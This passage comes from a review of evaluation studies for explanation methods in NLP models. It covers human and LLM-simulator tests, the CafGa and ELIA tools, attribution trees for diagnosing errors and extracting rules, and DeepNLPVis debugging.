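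The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings didn't predict which explanations helped with edited inputs. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, although those explanations had no clear benefit. This is the most direct evidence here that people's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them.

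Hase and Bansal didn't test any trees, but their test with edited inputs would suit them if some edits changed more than one word. Suppose someone deletes both "not" and "good" from "not very good". A reader who subtracts the masking scores from the total of −3 would predict +6 for what remains. The tree correctly shows that "very" alone scores 0. Comparing people's predictions with a tree, with a heat map and with no explanation would test the main claim for hierarchical explanations, but none of these studies did so.

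### Language models as test subjects

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of the human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that these models often score well without using the explanations. The study tested four language models with explanations in the form of word scores, written reasons or concepts extracted from the network. Three of them improved slightly when given explanations, but Llama 3.1 8B did not.

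Simulators given only a task description and the class names still predicted the explained model's outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets, where always giving the true label would score 50%. On IMDB they gave the true label almost every time, whatever the explanation. They were classifying the reviews on their own, as Chen and colleagues' workers could have done.

An obvious fix, hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1", means an explanation can score well by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation that just names the predicted class. It outscored every real concept-based method, though it contains no information about how the model works. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind and using extra examples that the model gets wrong. Both recommendations would improve human studies too.

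### CafGa and ELIA

Small trials of the recent tools for large language models have mostly measured whether people like them. Boyle and colleagues had ten people, six of them with experience in machine learning, build explanations with CafGa, which lets users choose the groups of words to score. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices gave it 3.0 for ease of use but 6.3 for helping them understand the model. The experienced users gave it 5.0 and 5.8.

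Four experts then chose the most helpful of three explanations for the same output. They preferred the human-made groupings 64% of the time, those from MExGen 28% and those from PartitionSHAP, another automatic method, 8%. The human-made groupings had the largest advantage on questions that require combining several facts, where people could separate the relevant clauses. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. Their comparison also measures *perceived* helpfulness, and people unsurprisingly find other people's groupings more natural than an algorithm's.

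ELIA displays word attributions and circuits with a commentary written by a second AI model. Eidt and Feldhus tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the tool makes the explanations more accessible to beginners, but they don't describe a group that worked without the commentary, and the questions may have been easy. With scores this close to the maximum, differences between groups would be hard to detect.

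The interviews are more informative than the scores. Students found the word-attribution heat map confusing and the main circuit graph overwhelming, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. A student could also understand ELIA's commentaries and still be wrong about the model, since an automated check confirmed only 181 of the 204 claims in the commentaries on word attributions.

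### Diagnosing a wrong prediction

Finding the cause of an error is probably the most natural use for a tree. Singh and colleagues inferred from the tree for the "great ensemble cast" review that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the review's two main phrases. They didn't check this by swapping in other phrases with the same sentiments. HEDGE and ACD also pointed to different causes for another error, so a diagnosis from one tree is better treated as a guess to test.

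Singh and colleagues also used ACD to look for bias in a dataset. An image network recognised a hockey puck partly from the player's skates, and "puck" scored higher than the other likely classes only when ACD merged the puck and skate regions. The network could therefore misclassify a photograph of a puck by itself, which would be easy to test.

### Extracting phrase rules

A tree can also suggest rules that a classifier seems to follow. Jin and colleagues built trees for TACRED sentences and kept the phrases whose scores passed a threshold. From one LSTM prediction, they extracted the rule that "a sister" next to a person's name indicates the sibling relation. CD missed this rule. Other patterns included "chief engineer of the" before an organisation, which indicated its top members, and a nationality followed by "citizen", which indicated a person's origin. On SST-2, they found the negative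 patterns "neither funny nor provocative" and "kill the suspense".

These rules are sensible, but Jin and colleagues don't report how often the model follows them. They also generated TACRED explanations only for correct predictions that named an actual relation, so the analysis excluded any sentence in which "a sister" wrongly triggered the sibling relation. It would be best to test such a rule before relying on it, by inserting the phrase into new sentences, including ones where it ought not to matter, and counting how often the prediction changes.

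### Debugging with DeepNLPVis

Li and colleagues went further than the other teams, because the experts who used their tool changed the data and the models. Besides the misleading word "dvd", one expert noticed that BERT treated "superficial" as strongly negative until the last layer, where it treated the word as positive. The training data contained "a superficial way" labelled positive and "the superficial way" labelled negative. When a news classifier mislabelled a business story about Google's share offering, the expert traced the error to the word "google", which BERT associated with technology at every layer.

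A second expert found that an LSTM using ELMo's word vectors relied heavily on "deceptively", which occurred in 35 positive training examples and one negative. Counting words by label would also have flagged "deceptively" and "dvd". But many words appear mostly under one label, and the tool adds evidence about which of them the model uses.

It's harder to say whether the tool leads to better models. The eight sentences that BERT got right after the data corrections probably came from the training set, since that is what the tool displays. Li and colleagues don't report test accuracy for the corrections alone. The second expert raised the LSTM's test accuracy from 88.5% to 89.3% by training it to imitate BERT, a standard technique that doesn't require an explanation of either model.

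Li and colleagues then interviewed five experts, who took about 25 minutes to learn the tool and liked it. But these experts had helped specify what it should do, and nobody tried to debug the same models without it for comparison. Kennedy and colleagues' work on hate speech is better evidence that explanations can help fix a model, because they compared their SOC-based training with simpler remedies and measured the results on new text.
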